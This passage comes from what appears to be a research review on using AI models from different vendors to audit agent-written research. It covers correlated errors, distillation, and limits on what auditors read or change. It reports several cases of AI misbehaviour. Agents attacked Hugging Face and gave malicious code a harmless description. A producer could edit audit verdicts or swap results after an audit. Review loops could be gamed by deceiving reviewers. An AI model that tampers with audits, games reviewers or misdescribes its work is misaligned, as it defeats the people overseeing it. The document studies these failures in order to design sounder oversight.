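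Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the trend is not just a result of better models agreeing on correct answers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different method, which makes it more credible. Possible causes include overlapping training data and training on other models' outputs. Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the trend has continued. If it has, each new generation of models makes a second vendor a little less useful as protection against shared errors.

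### Ten agents on the same chains of work

Multiple-choice questions are very different from research. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) comes closer with BOBA-Bench, which tests coding agents on long stretches of software development. The benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, each chain drawn from the history of a real open-source project. The agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and builds on the code left from earlier requests. It completes the chain if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

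Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI each attempted all 280 chains. On the first attempt, the weakest model completed 38% of them and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67%. All ten models completed the same 16% of the chains, or about 45, and none completed another 16%. If each model's successes had been spread randomly across the chains, the expected number completed by all ten would have been about 0.3, and the expected number completed by none about 0.2.

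The contrast is large, but independence here would require every chain to be equally hard for a given model, which nobody expects. The count shows that the same chains are hard for models from four vendors, as Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning would predict. It doesn't show that the models misunderstood the same things, since ten agents can fail a chain at ten different points.

Some of the chains that no agent solved may also be faulty. Language models wrote the requests from tests that the agents never saw, and any agent will fail if a request leaves out something the tests require. Cuadron and Gupta had three model families check every request and removed chains that failed later checks. People have not yet reviewed the requests.

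The paper's more telling observation is that stronger models clear more of the hard requests, "not different ones". The stronger agents could mostly do whatever the weaker ones could, so there was little of the complementary pattern that Littlewood and Miller hoped for. The ten models' first attempts together completed 84% of the chains, and Claude Opus 5.5 alone completed the same share in eight attempts. The comparison is rough because the other nine models are weaker, but on this work adding those nine, six of them from other vendors, helped about as much as giving Opus 5.5 seven more attempts.

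### Judges that err together

In BOBA-Bench, the models do the work themselves. Several studies from 2026 measure how much models' mistakes overlap when they act as judges, which is closer to what an auditor does.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judge had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ their average error correlation:

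$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The formula gives 2.18 independent votes for the nine judges. For two judges, as in a cross-vendor audit, a correlation of 0.39 gives 1.44, so the second judge adds a little less than half an independent vote. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, equivalent to 1.72 and 1.25 votes respectively, so the choice of second model can matter a great deal.

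All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unlike in BOBA-Bench, how hard the items are for people explains little of this. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, and this accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The models seem to have difficulties that people don't, such as a tendency to see contradictions where people see none. This tendency accounts for about half of the wrong labels on the items every judge got wrong.

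The nine judges voting together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a similar dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. As with self-preference, the judge's ability seems to matter more than diversity.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) directly compared model families and found that ten judges with openly available weights were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Family membership did not neatly explain the overlap in their errors, although the researchers had predicted that errors would correlate more strongly within a family than across families. They also trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The errors of these two judges had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24, which is roughly a third lower.

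Even a different type of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how ordinary language models and two specialised judging models, made by different vendors, graded work against written criteria. The specialised models made many of the same errors as the language models, and moving to each vendor's more expensive models did not help. When one specialised model, Jev, was confident and wrong, the language models made nearly all of the same errors, although their instructions warned against the overly literal reading Jev is known for.

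The researchers list several possible causes, including literal reading by every judge, similar training and a reluctance to award top grades, and write that their data cannot separate them. Human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the shared errors reflect rules that no judge had seen. Audits carry the same risk, since two models can agree with each other and both misapply a rulebook that doesn't state what its writers intended.

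Together, the judging studies make the third premise, that a reviewer from the producer's family misses the producer's errors, more plausible. They also suggest that reviewers from other families miss those errors, which greatly weakens the fourth premise. A second vendor's model is usually somewhat more independent of the producer than a model from the producer's own family, but it is seldom close to fully independent, and some pairs of models from different vendors share many errors.

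### Why a shared wrong answer is not yet a missed error

None of these figures can be used as the auditor's miss rate, $m(x)$, because they come from models answering questions from scratch, whereas an auditor is given the producer's work and must decide whether something is wrong with it. An auditor of the treatment-effect increment, for example, would only have to compare the report with the code, and a model that would have made the same mistake could still make that comparison.

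An auditor may also accept faulty work on a task it would have done correctly itself, because the explanation is fluent and the producer's tests pass. The agents in BOBA-Bench completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests, but were only slightly more accurate than chance when Cuadron and Gupta asked them to judge finished code.

Kim and colleagues found that each model they examined as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. But they simulated the judging by using each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key. The judge never read the other model's answer, so it could not revise its own in response, even to abandon a correct one. Their result therefore shows what would happen if reviewing an answer were the same as answering the question.

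Even on that assumption, their 60% figure overstates the danger, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the auditor would also err on half of the tasks the producer gets wrong, and would repeat the producer's mistake in 60% of those cases. It would then share only 30% of the producer's errors. On the other 70% it would reach a different answer, right or wrong, and that disagreement would be a reason to look more closely.

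Engineers have for decades detected errors by comparing the outputs of separate programs. Knight and Leveson describe the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount, even if it isn't known which program is wrong. Kohli's data suggest that the same approach would catch some shared failures among models. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, they did not all give the same wrong label.

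An auditor can use disagreement in this way only if it works out its own answer, preferably before it reads the producer's. This takes more work than reading a report, and it leads to false blocks whenever the auditor is wrong. It also works best for results with a definite value, such as an error rate that the auditor can recompute. Many faults in agent-written research are of another kind, such as test data that leaked into training or a planned experiment that the agent never ran. The correlations measured on multiple-choice questions and sentence labels are weak evidence of whether models from two vendors both miss the same faults of this kind. To find out, researchers would have to collect real errors from a producer, give the same files and instructions to auditors from its own vendor and from others, and count what each one misses.

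## Why models from different companies still resemble each other

Whether a second developer's model catches an error depends largely on where the error came from. Developers train on much the same public text, so a mistake in that text can end up in all of their models. Other mistakes are shared by only some developers, because they use the same supplier or because one trained its model on another's answers. The auditing model is most likely to notice a mistake that comes from a single developer's training.

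### Similar answers to open questions

Models from different companies give similar answers even to requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or describing a product, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of the same range of iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Answers picked at random from all those collected scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

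Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy, because answers to unrelated requests have no topic in common. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. That is close to the bottom of the range for different models, so much of the resemblance may come from answering the same request. The shared request doesn't explain all the similarity, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. But those original pairs came from one model answering repeatedly, so they provide little evidence about models from different vendors.

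Neither study includes human answers for comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time involved a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The models may simply reproduce what people write. This is still a problem for an auditor, because a model that reproduces common human writing will also reproduce common human mistakes.

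Asking a model to avoid the obvious answer would cost less than buying a second model, but it did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas when Schaeffer and colleagues tried it. Their five rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, did spread out the embeddings of its answers considerably.

### Errors in the public record

Language models learn first from large collections of websites, books, code and papers. Dong and Chen think it plausible that leading developers' collections largely overlap. They concede that where the shared literature is wrong, the research agent and an auditor from another developer can both be confidently wrong.

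Suppose a chemistry handbook misprints the energy barrier of a reaction as 25 kilojoules per mole instead of the measured 52, and later papers and websites copy the error. A research agent simulates the reaction and gets 50. It concludes that its method doubles the true barrier, adds a correction factor of one half and reports that the corrected method agrees with experiment. An auditor from another vendor confirms that the report matches the code and finds 25 in every source it checks, so it passes the increment.

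Dong and Chen propose a layer of deterministic checks for errors that a second vendor cannot fix. In this example, a script would help only if its author had not taken the reference value from the same handbook. Catching the error requires going back to the original measurement or repeating it. An auditor from any vendor could check the original measurement if it were instructed to trace important constants to their first source and that source were available.

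Text written by earlier models adds new errors to the web. If a popular model explains a statistical test wrongly, its users may post the explanation online, where other developers collect it for training. Their models can then repeat the mistake, even though no company set out to copy another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that model-written text in training data may explain the resemblance they found, but they could not test this because the companies keep their training details private.

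Developers can try to filter such text out, but it is hard to recognise. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to collect human answers for their comparison, paying people online to respond to three prompts. They dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Shared suppliers and shared targets

After a model has learned from public text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and in practice environments. An environment is software that sets the model a task, such as repairing a program, and scores the result. Developers can buy the examples, ratings and environments from outside firms, and one firm can supply several developers. If that firm's raters prefer a confident conclusion to an admission that the data are inconclusive, each customer's model will learn to write overconfident conclusions,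 and probably to accept them from others. The failed trial suggests that a model can also pick up another model's habits when a paid contributor pastes in that model's answer and a developer buys it as human work and trains on it.

Two companies can teach their models the same habit without sharing a supplier. If both reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, both models may come to treat passing tests as proof that a program is correct. An auditor trained this way might have accepted the treatment-effect code because it ran without errors. Public benchmarks also encourage similar habits, because developers who compete on the same tests tend to keep the training methods that raise their scores.

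This could explain why accurate models from different companies so often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. But shared text would produce the same pattern, and the two causes cannot be separated using leaderboard answers. Contracts with data suppliers are also usually private, so there is little public evidence about how much the data bought by any two companies overlaps.

An error can be specific to one company's models. Suppose a company trained its research agent in environments that used an old version of a simulation library. The library's random noise function took a variance in that version but takes a standard deviation in the current one. The agent needs noise with a variance of 4, which is a standard deviation of 2, and passes 4 to the current function. The noise is therefore twice as large as the report states. A second model from the same company, trained in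 the same environments, reads the line as correct, while another company's model that learned the current version flags it.

A second vendor is worth paying for in this case, but the benefit depends on details that a buyer can't see. If both companies had bought the environments from the same supplier, both models might have accepted the line as correct. An auditor could also find the error without knowing the library, by generating a thousand noise values and measuring their spread.

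### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate method, which leading companies apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. When the teacher belongs to another company, the two companies' models become more alike, because the student learns to imitate the teacher's reasoning, including its bad habits. Training only on examples that end in a correct answer removes some errors, but it keeps careless steps that didn't affect the answer.

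In that post, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar claims that month in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter describes methods that not only copy a model's reasoning but also use the model for synthetic data generation and preference training.

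In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports one of the more specific claims, that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports another, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable model.

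The most detailed accusation, made in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), concerns Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. According to Infobae's summary, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), operators linked to Alibaba held more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Reportedly, they added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used those records to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

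Few of the accused companies have answered in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims when *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported them. Alibaba did not respond to Chen and Zhang (2026) for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The expert they quote, Tian Feng, used to work for SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well. He says that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. China threatened countermeasures in response to possible American restrictions, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Critics also point out that American developers are accused of training on other people's data without permission.

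Distillation between vendors also happens outside China. According to an OpenAI statement reported by Engadget, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. If so, a GPT producer and a Grok auditor also share some lineage.

These claims need some caution because the accusers compete with the accused or want to restrict them, and the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own information. Records of requests can show what someone asked Claude, but not how much the answers changed another model. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* adds that the figures do not mean the Chinese models are copies of Claude, and that some experts doubt that distillation alone explains their progress.

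Even so, the claims are specific enough to affect the choice of auditor. Anthropic and the agencies say that Qwen, Kimi and GLM (Z.AI's model family) learned from Claude, so these models may be less independent as auditors of Claude's work. The claims also complicate the BOBA-Bench result, in which models from four vendors tended to fail the same chains of work. Two of those vendors were Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.AI's name in China), so if the accusations are right, the four vendors' models were less independent of each other than they appeared.

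### Traits that the training text does not mention

A student might also pick up traits of its teacher that the training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the outputs that contained only numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered "cat".

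The original experiments worked mostly when teacher and student started from the same weights, the values that training adjusts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the proposed explanation. When the two models start from the same weights, training the student to produce the teacher's output also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. This need not happen when they start from different weights.

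Later tests mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals would transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and OLMo, an open model from another developer, and found no transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen model trained on these sequences then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on them did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. These runs used one random seed per setting, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

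Tang and colleagues tested which similarities between teacher and student matter, using small models whose training history is public. They counted a student as affected if its preference for the target animal was stronger than in every comparison student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students were affected, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, 14% were affected, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. The effect therefore does not require shared weights, but it is much stronger with them.

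Skills can also pass this way, and they are closer to what matters in an audit. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words answered unrelated everyday instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model trained on those answers and became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

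The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions after training. But Tang and colleagues did find transfer in one small model after training all of its weights, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on LoRA.

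None of these experiments shows a research error passing from one model to another. They also concern training, and an auditor that only reads a producer's report isn't trained on it. They matter for audits because they show that models with a common base model are more closely related than models with a common teacher. They probably understate what distillation between companies can transfer, since lists of numbers carry little meaning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and Tang and colleagues both cite studies in which preferences did pass between model families through ordinary prose, and Alibaba allegedly collected written-out reasoning rather than lists of numbers.

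### What counts as a different vendor?

The requirement for a different vendor is easy to apply to Claude and GPT, but two vendors can sell the same model. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell access to Claude, so a laboratory could use one for its producer and the other for its auditor and still run both agents on the same weights. Dong and Chen's software checks the vendors named in a configuration file and relies on the operator to name them truthfully. An operator who entered Amazon and Google could pass the check with two copies of one model.

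A product built on another company's published weights is almost as close. A firm could fine-tune one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, sell it under a new name and offer it as an auditor for work by Qwen. Further training can leave a model's mistakes nearly unchanged. In the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used, a Llama model for images and text and a related text-only Llama model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Both came from Meta, but fine-tuning by a second company might change a model just as little.

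Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, agreed even more closely in the same data. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. The models may share weights, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

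An auditor distilled from the producer has its own weights, so it resembles the producer less than an auditor with the same weights would. How much the two models' errors overlap depends on what the auditor learned from the producer. For example, if the producer is Claude and the auditor learned programming from Claude's answers but statistics from elsewhere, it may share Claude's programming errors and still catch Claude's statistical errors.

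Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. If that is true, a laboratory that used Kimi to audit Claude's research at the time may occasionally have received audits written by Claude.

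Two vendors that share a data supplier would ordinarily still count as different vendors, and a rule against pairing their models might leave no auditor to choose. The shared supplier also makes the models alike only in what they learned from its data. That similarity could completely hide the noise error from the auditor without affecting whether it notices a missing experiment.

Ranking possible auditors by how much lineage they share with the producer is more useful than sorting them into "same" and "different". Identical weights are the closest relation, followed by a common base model, distillation, common suppliers and shared public text. Public text comes last because changing the vendor does little to reduce that overlap. This order is a judgement from the evidence above, since no experiment has compared all these relations in auditors checking the same research.

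### What a buyer can find out

Some facts about a model's lineage are easy to check. A cloud company normally lists the developer of each model it sells. If a model's weights are public, its documentation often names the base model, and anyone can compare its files with those of a suspected parent. Kim and colleagues could look up the base architecture of the open models in their study, but could not always do so for the proprietary ones.

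If a model is closed, a buyer can test for resemblance by giving the producer and the proposed auditor the same questions from the laboratory's field that have known answers, and counting how often both make the same mistake. An unusually high count is a reason to choose another auditor, even if nobody can explain why the models share those mistakes.

Vendors generally keep the rest private, including the text they collected, how much of it other models wrote, which contractors they hired and whether they trained on a rival's outputs. Most of what the public knows about distillation comes from companies that say they were targets and could search their own records. Those records would not help if a developer bought conversations with a rival's model from a third party, which Martindale describes as hard to stop. A buyer can ask a vendor to state in the contract whether it trained the auditor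 on the producer's outputs, but can rarely verify the answer.

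## What the auditor may read and what it may change

A laboratory can rarely verify how a vendor trained its model, but it can decide which files the auditor reads and which each agent may change. An auditor from another vendor may still adopt the producer's explanation if it reads that explanation before the data. An audit also proves little if the producer can replace the audited files afterwards.

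An independent audit needs three separations. *Separation of weights* means the producer and the auditor run on different trained models. *Separation of context* means the auditor does not see the producer's prompts, reasoning or summaries. *Separation of credentials* means neither agent's permissions let it alter the other's record.

### A failure that each separation prevents

An auditor with different weights from the research agent helps when the agent's own model would approve the work because it would have done the same. In their work on BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta had ten models do 21,800 reviews of finished code, including code the reviewing models had written. Each of the three GPT reviewers accepted between 68% and 82% of its own wrong code, but only 37% to 52% of the wrong code that other models had written. Neither hiding the author's notes nor setting file permissions would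 fix this, because the reviewer misjudges the code itself.

The gap was 15 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and about five points or less for the other six reviewers. The GPT reviewers also rejected 45% to 61% of correct code written by other models, compared with 14% to 34% of their own correct code, so they were stricter with other models' code whether it was right or wrong. Because the comparison groups other GPT models with models from other vendors, it is evidence for using different weights, but not specifically for using a different vendor.

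Using an auditor from a different developer does not help catch an error when every model accepts the same explanation of the work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of agents that look for bugs in proposed code changes, includes a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites. A condition in the code was wrong, but a comment beside it and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do. Every model in the test approved the change. Without the comment and the description, a reviewer would have had to work out what the condition actually did.

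Separate credentials prevent tampering. If the auditor rejects the treatment-effect increment because the code never uses propensities, a producer that can write to the auditor's folder could change the verdict to a pass. It could also submit sound work, pass the audit and then replace the results file. An auditor with too much access may repair the code and then approve its own repair. Choosing the auditor's vendor well and strictly limiting what it may read don't prevent any of this, so CrossAudit uses two repositories.

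*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of access for the auditors in its research system. The usual auditor can read files, search them and use shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), but has no tool for writing or editing. A second kind can also run code to reproduce a result. It has read-only access to the research files and saves its own scripts in a separate folder. Making the files read-only is more reliable than withholding editing tools, since shell commands can ordinarily alter files too.

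### How ARIS limits what the reviewer sees

Yang and colleagues designed their open-source system, ARIS, around the first two separations. It consists mainly of instruction files, called skills, that guide a coding agent through a machine-learning project from the literature search to the manuscript. By default, version 0.4, from April 2026, paired a producer from the Claude family with a reviewer from the GPT family, or the reverse, and sent review requests to GPT-5.4 unless the user chose another model. This pairing was only a recommendation, and ARIS would also run with both models from one family. ARIS has grown quickly, from 21 skills at its first release to more than 65, so newer versions may have other defaults.

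To request a review, the producer sends the reviewer file paths and an objective, but no summary. The reviewer then opens the files and assesses the work independently. Yang and colleagues explain that a reviewer that starts from a summary assesses the producer's framing instead of the work, which makes shared errors more likely.

The producer can still influence the audit under this rule, because it chooses the paths. If the agent that trusted its incomplete launch script had sent a reviewer only that script and the results, without the original plan, the reviewer would have missed the same four experiments. A laboratory can avoid this by choosing the list of files before the research begins, or by letting the reviewer read the whole repository.

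ARIS gives a reviewer one of three levels of access: the manuscript alone, the manuscript with its result files and other supporting documents, or the whole repository, including the code. In the treatment-effect case, the result files would have confirmed the improvement, but only a reviewer with the code could discover that the explanation was false.

A separate setting determines whether the reviewer starts each round in a fresh conversation or continues the previous one. A reviewer that continues can check whether the producer fixed the problems it raised, but it may have accepted a poor excuse in the producer's replies. Starting fresh removes those replies, but the reviewer then has no record of the earlier problems. ARIS uses a fresh conversation by default and requires one for the final check of the manuscript. One compromise would be to give a fresh reviewer the list of unresolved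 problems without the producer's answers.

### One false claim in three stages

ARIS checks experimental claims in three stages. Suppose the treatment-effect report had also claimed that the new method reduces error across standard datasets, although the agent had tested only one.

The first stage takes place after the experiments. A reviewer with access to the whole repository looks for five faults:

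- reference answers that came from a model instead of the dataset
- scores that the code scales by the model's own predictions
- reported numbers that do not match the output files
- metrics that the report describes but the code never runs
- claims that go beyond the datasets, random seeds or settings tested

The reviewer finds only one dataset and records a failure for the last of these. This audit is advisory, so the research can continue, but the failure stays attached to the claim.

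In the second stage, ARIS compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported, partially supported or invalidated. Because of the earlier failure, the claim about standard datasets cannot count as fully supported, so ARIS records it in a ledger of claims as partially supported, with the single dataset as its evidence. The producer should now narrow the claim's wording.

In the third stage, a fresh reviewer compares the manuscript with the ledger and the raw files. If the producer corrected the results section but forgot the abstract, the reviewer flags the abstract for claiming too much. The reviewer also looks for numbers that don't match, results from only the best random seed, and settings that differ from those in the experiment files.

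The middle stage is the weakest. The paper lists it as a skill that does not use the reviewer, so the producer apparently rules on its own claims. A failure in the first stage limits that ruling, but otherwise the producer can mistakenly approve a false claim.

The treatment-effect report's false claim that propensities helped produce the gain might therefore pass all three stages. The first stage covers five faults, and this is not one of them. In the second, the producer could mark the claim as supported because the error did fall. The third mainly checks numbers, and the numbers are correct. The final reviewer might notice the problem by reading the code, or if a settings file named the technique, but none of the listed checks directly tests whether the code implements the method in the manuscript.

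Yang and colleagues document only one run of the review loop from start to finish. Over about eight hours one night, the system completed four rounds of review and revision, launched more than 20 experiments and removed claims the evidence did not support. The reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. They do not generalise from this one case and write that it is not causal evidence that a reviewer from another model family is better than one from the same family.

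The higher score is also weak evidence of better research, because the producer spent the night revising the paper to satisfy the reviewer that gave the score. Yang and colleagues warn that such a loop can overfit to the reviewer's preferences, and that a producer trying to raise its score quickly will use "various methods to deceive the reviewers".

ARIS keeps its audit reports as text files within the project, and the ARIS paper describes no permission that would stop the agent being audited from editing them. A version history could reveal such an edit later, provided the agent cannot rewrite the history too.

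### When the auditor reads the producer's reasoning

The clearest warning about showing an auditor the producer's reasoning comes from an investigation of OpenAI's agents, which attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation.

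According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analysis did not plainly call this deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the original analysis might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous", The Indian Express reports.

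The investigation lacked two of the separations. The analysis agents read the other agents' reasoning and ran on a model from the same vendor, in some cases the same model. METR does not report a comparison with another vendor's model or with transcripts stripped of their reasoning, so it is unclear how much each missing separation contributed. Using another vendor's model would probably not have been enough on its own. In the Selenium task, every model trusted the false description, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites tests in which a single misleading document changed research agents' conclusions in about half of the cases.

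Better prompts reduced METR's difficulties somewhat, but METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Some of the errors had nothing to do with credulity, and hiding the reasoning would not have prevented them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

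METR could not have hidden the agents' reasoning, because one of the questions it had to answer was how they had reasoned. A research auditor usually has the narrower task of deciding whether the evidence supports the claims, and it can often do that without knowing the producer's reasoning.

### What the auditor misses without the records

Withholding too much from the auditor is also dangerous. Queen and colleagues tested this with the records of a project in which their system, running on Claude models, learned to classify stars whose brightness varies. They took 50 claims from the final report and falsified 25, for example by changing a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. They did this five times with different selections. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, using either the full records or only the report.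 The system and the auditor used models from different vendors in both conditions, so only the auditor's access changed.

They scored the auditor with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the auditor flags. If it flags $t$ of the 25 false claims and $f$ of the 25 sound ones,

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{25+t+f}$$

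The auditor's average F1 was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 without them. An F1 of 0.965 means it caught at least 23 of the 25 false claims, a recall of at least 93%. An F1 of 0.268 means it caught roughly four to eight, a recall of about 15% to 31%, depending on how many sound claims it wrongly flagged.

Much of this difference was inevitable, because a reader without the original results can't detect that a number in a report has been changed to another plausible value. The comparison between different kinds of records is more informative. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other producers, a research system called Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent, using whatever files each had left behind. The auditors did worse on both, even after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the false claims.

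In those tests, the auditors often failed to find evidence they had access to. The Kosmos report overstated one measure of how complete the star data were, giving 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file that held the true value. The coding agent's report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A laboratory that opens its whole repository therefore also has to organise it so that an auditor can trace a claim to the run behind it.

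DiscoveryAgent's records include the agents' conversations, so the auditor could read the producer's reasoning as well as its results. This did no visible harm, but harm was unlikely in this test because the researchers falsified the claims after the producer had finished, and its notes still described what had really happened. If a producer makes a false claim by mistake, its notes will support the claim. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving an auditor the records, but not for including the producer's reasoning in them.

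Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and the code, and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the saved records and an AI auditor they could question. The researchers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without it.

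This fourteenfold difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the four researchers without the auditor found only one planted error in total. The other group had both the extra records and help from AI, so the study can't show which mattered more. Even with both, a typical participant missed about nine in ten of the planted errors.

An auditor that reads a run's records can find errors that don't appear in the manuscript. In an earlier run on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers had told the producer to avoid that data. A reviewer of the manuscript would have seen only the good results. After the audit, the researchers went back to the last sound version, blocked the source and repeated the later work.

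Times Higher Education describes similar findings from a much larger study, in which 936 AI agents ran research projects over 12 weeks and criticised each other's work. When the agents judged work from the manuscript alone, they often overlooked errors in the experimental code. In the final week, one of the laboratories set up its own journal, where running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text. The article doesn't give the number of flaws, so it is unclear how much running the code added.

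Auditors may need explicit instructions to run anything. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, reading and searching made up 75% of the review agents' activity and running code only 8%. Running code is not always enough. The reviewers in the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta wrote and ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but counting only those reviews changed no acceptance rate by more than two percentage points. A reviewer that has misunderstood the task can write a test with the same misunderstanding. Re-running the original experiment, by contrast, shows whether the reported numbers can be reproduced.

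### Records and arguments

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In METR's investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong when it accepted the agents' justifications for their actions. The auditors in DiscoveryAgent needed results, code and a history of what had run. An auditor can have these records of the producer's work without the producer's justifications for it. The table shows one way to separate the two.

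| Material | How the auditor should use it |
|---|---|
| Code, settings, raw results, execution logs and version history | Read first |
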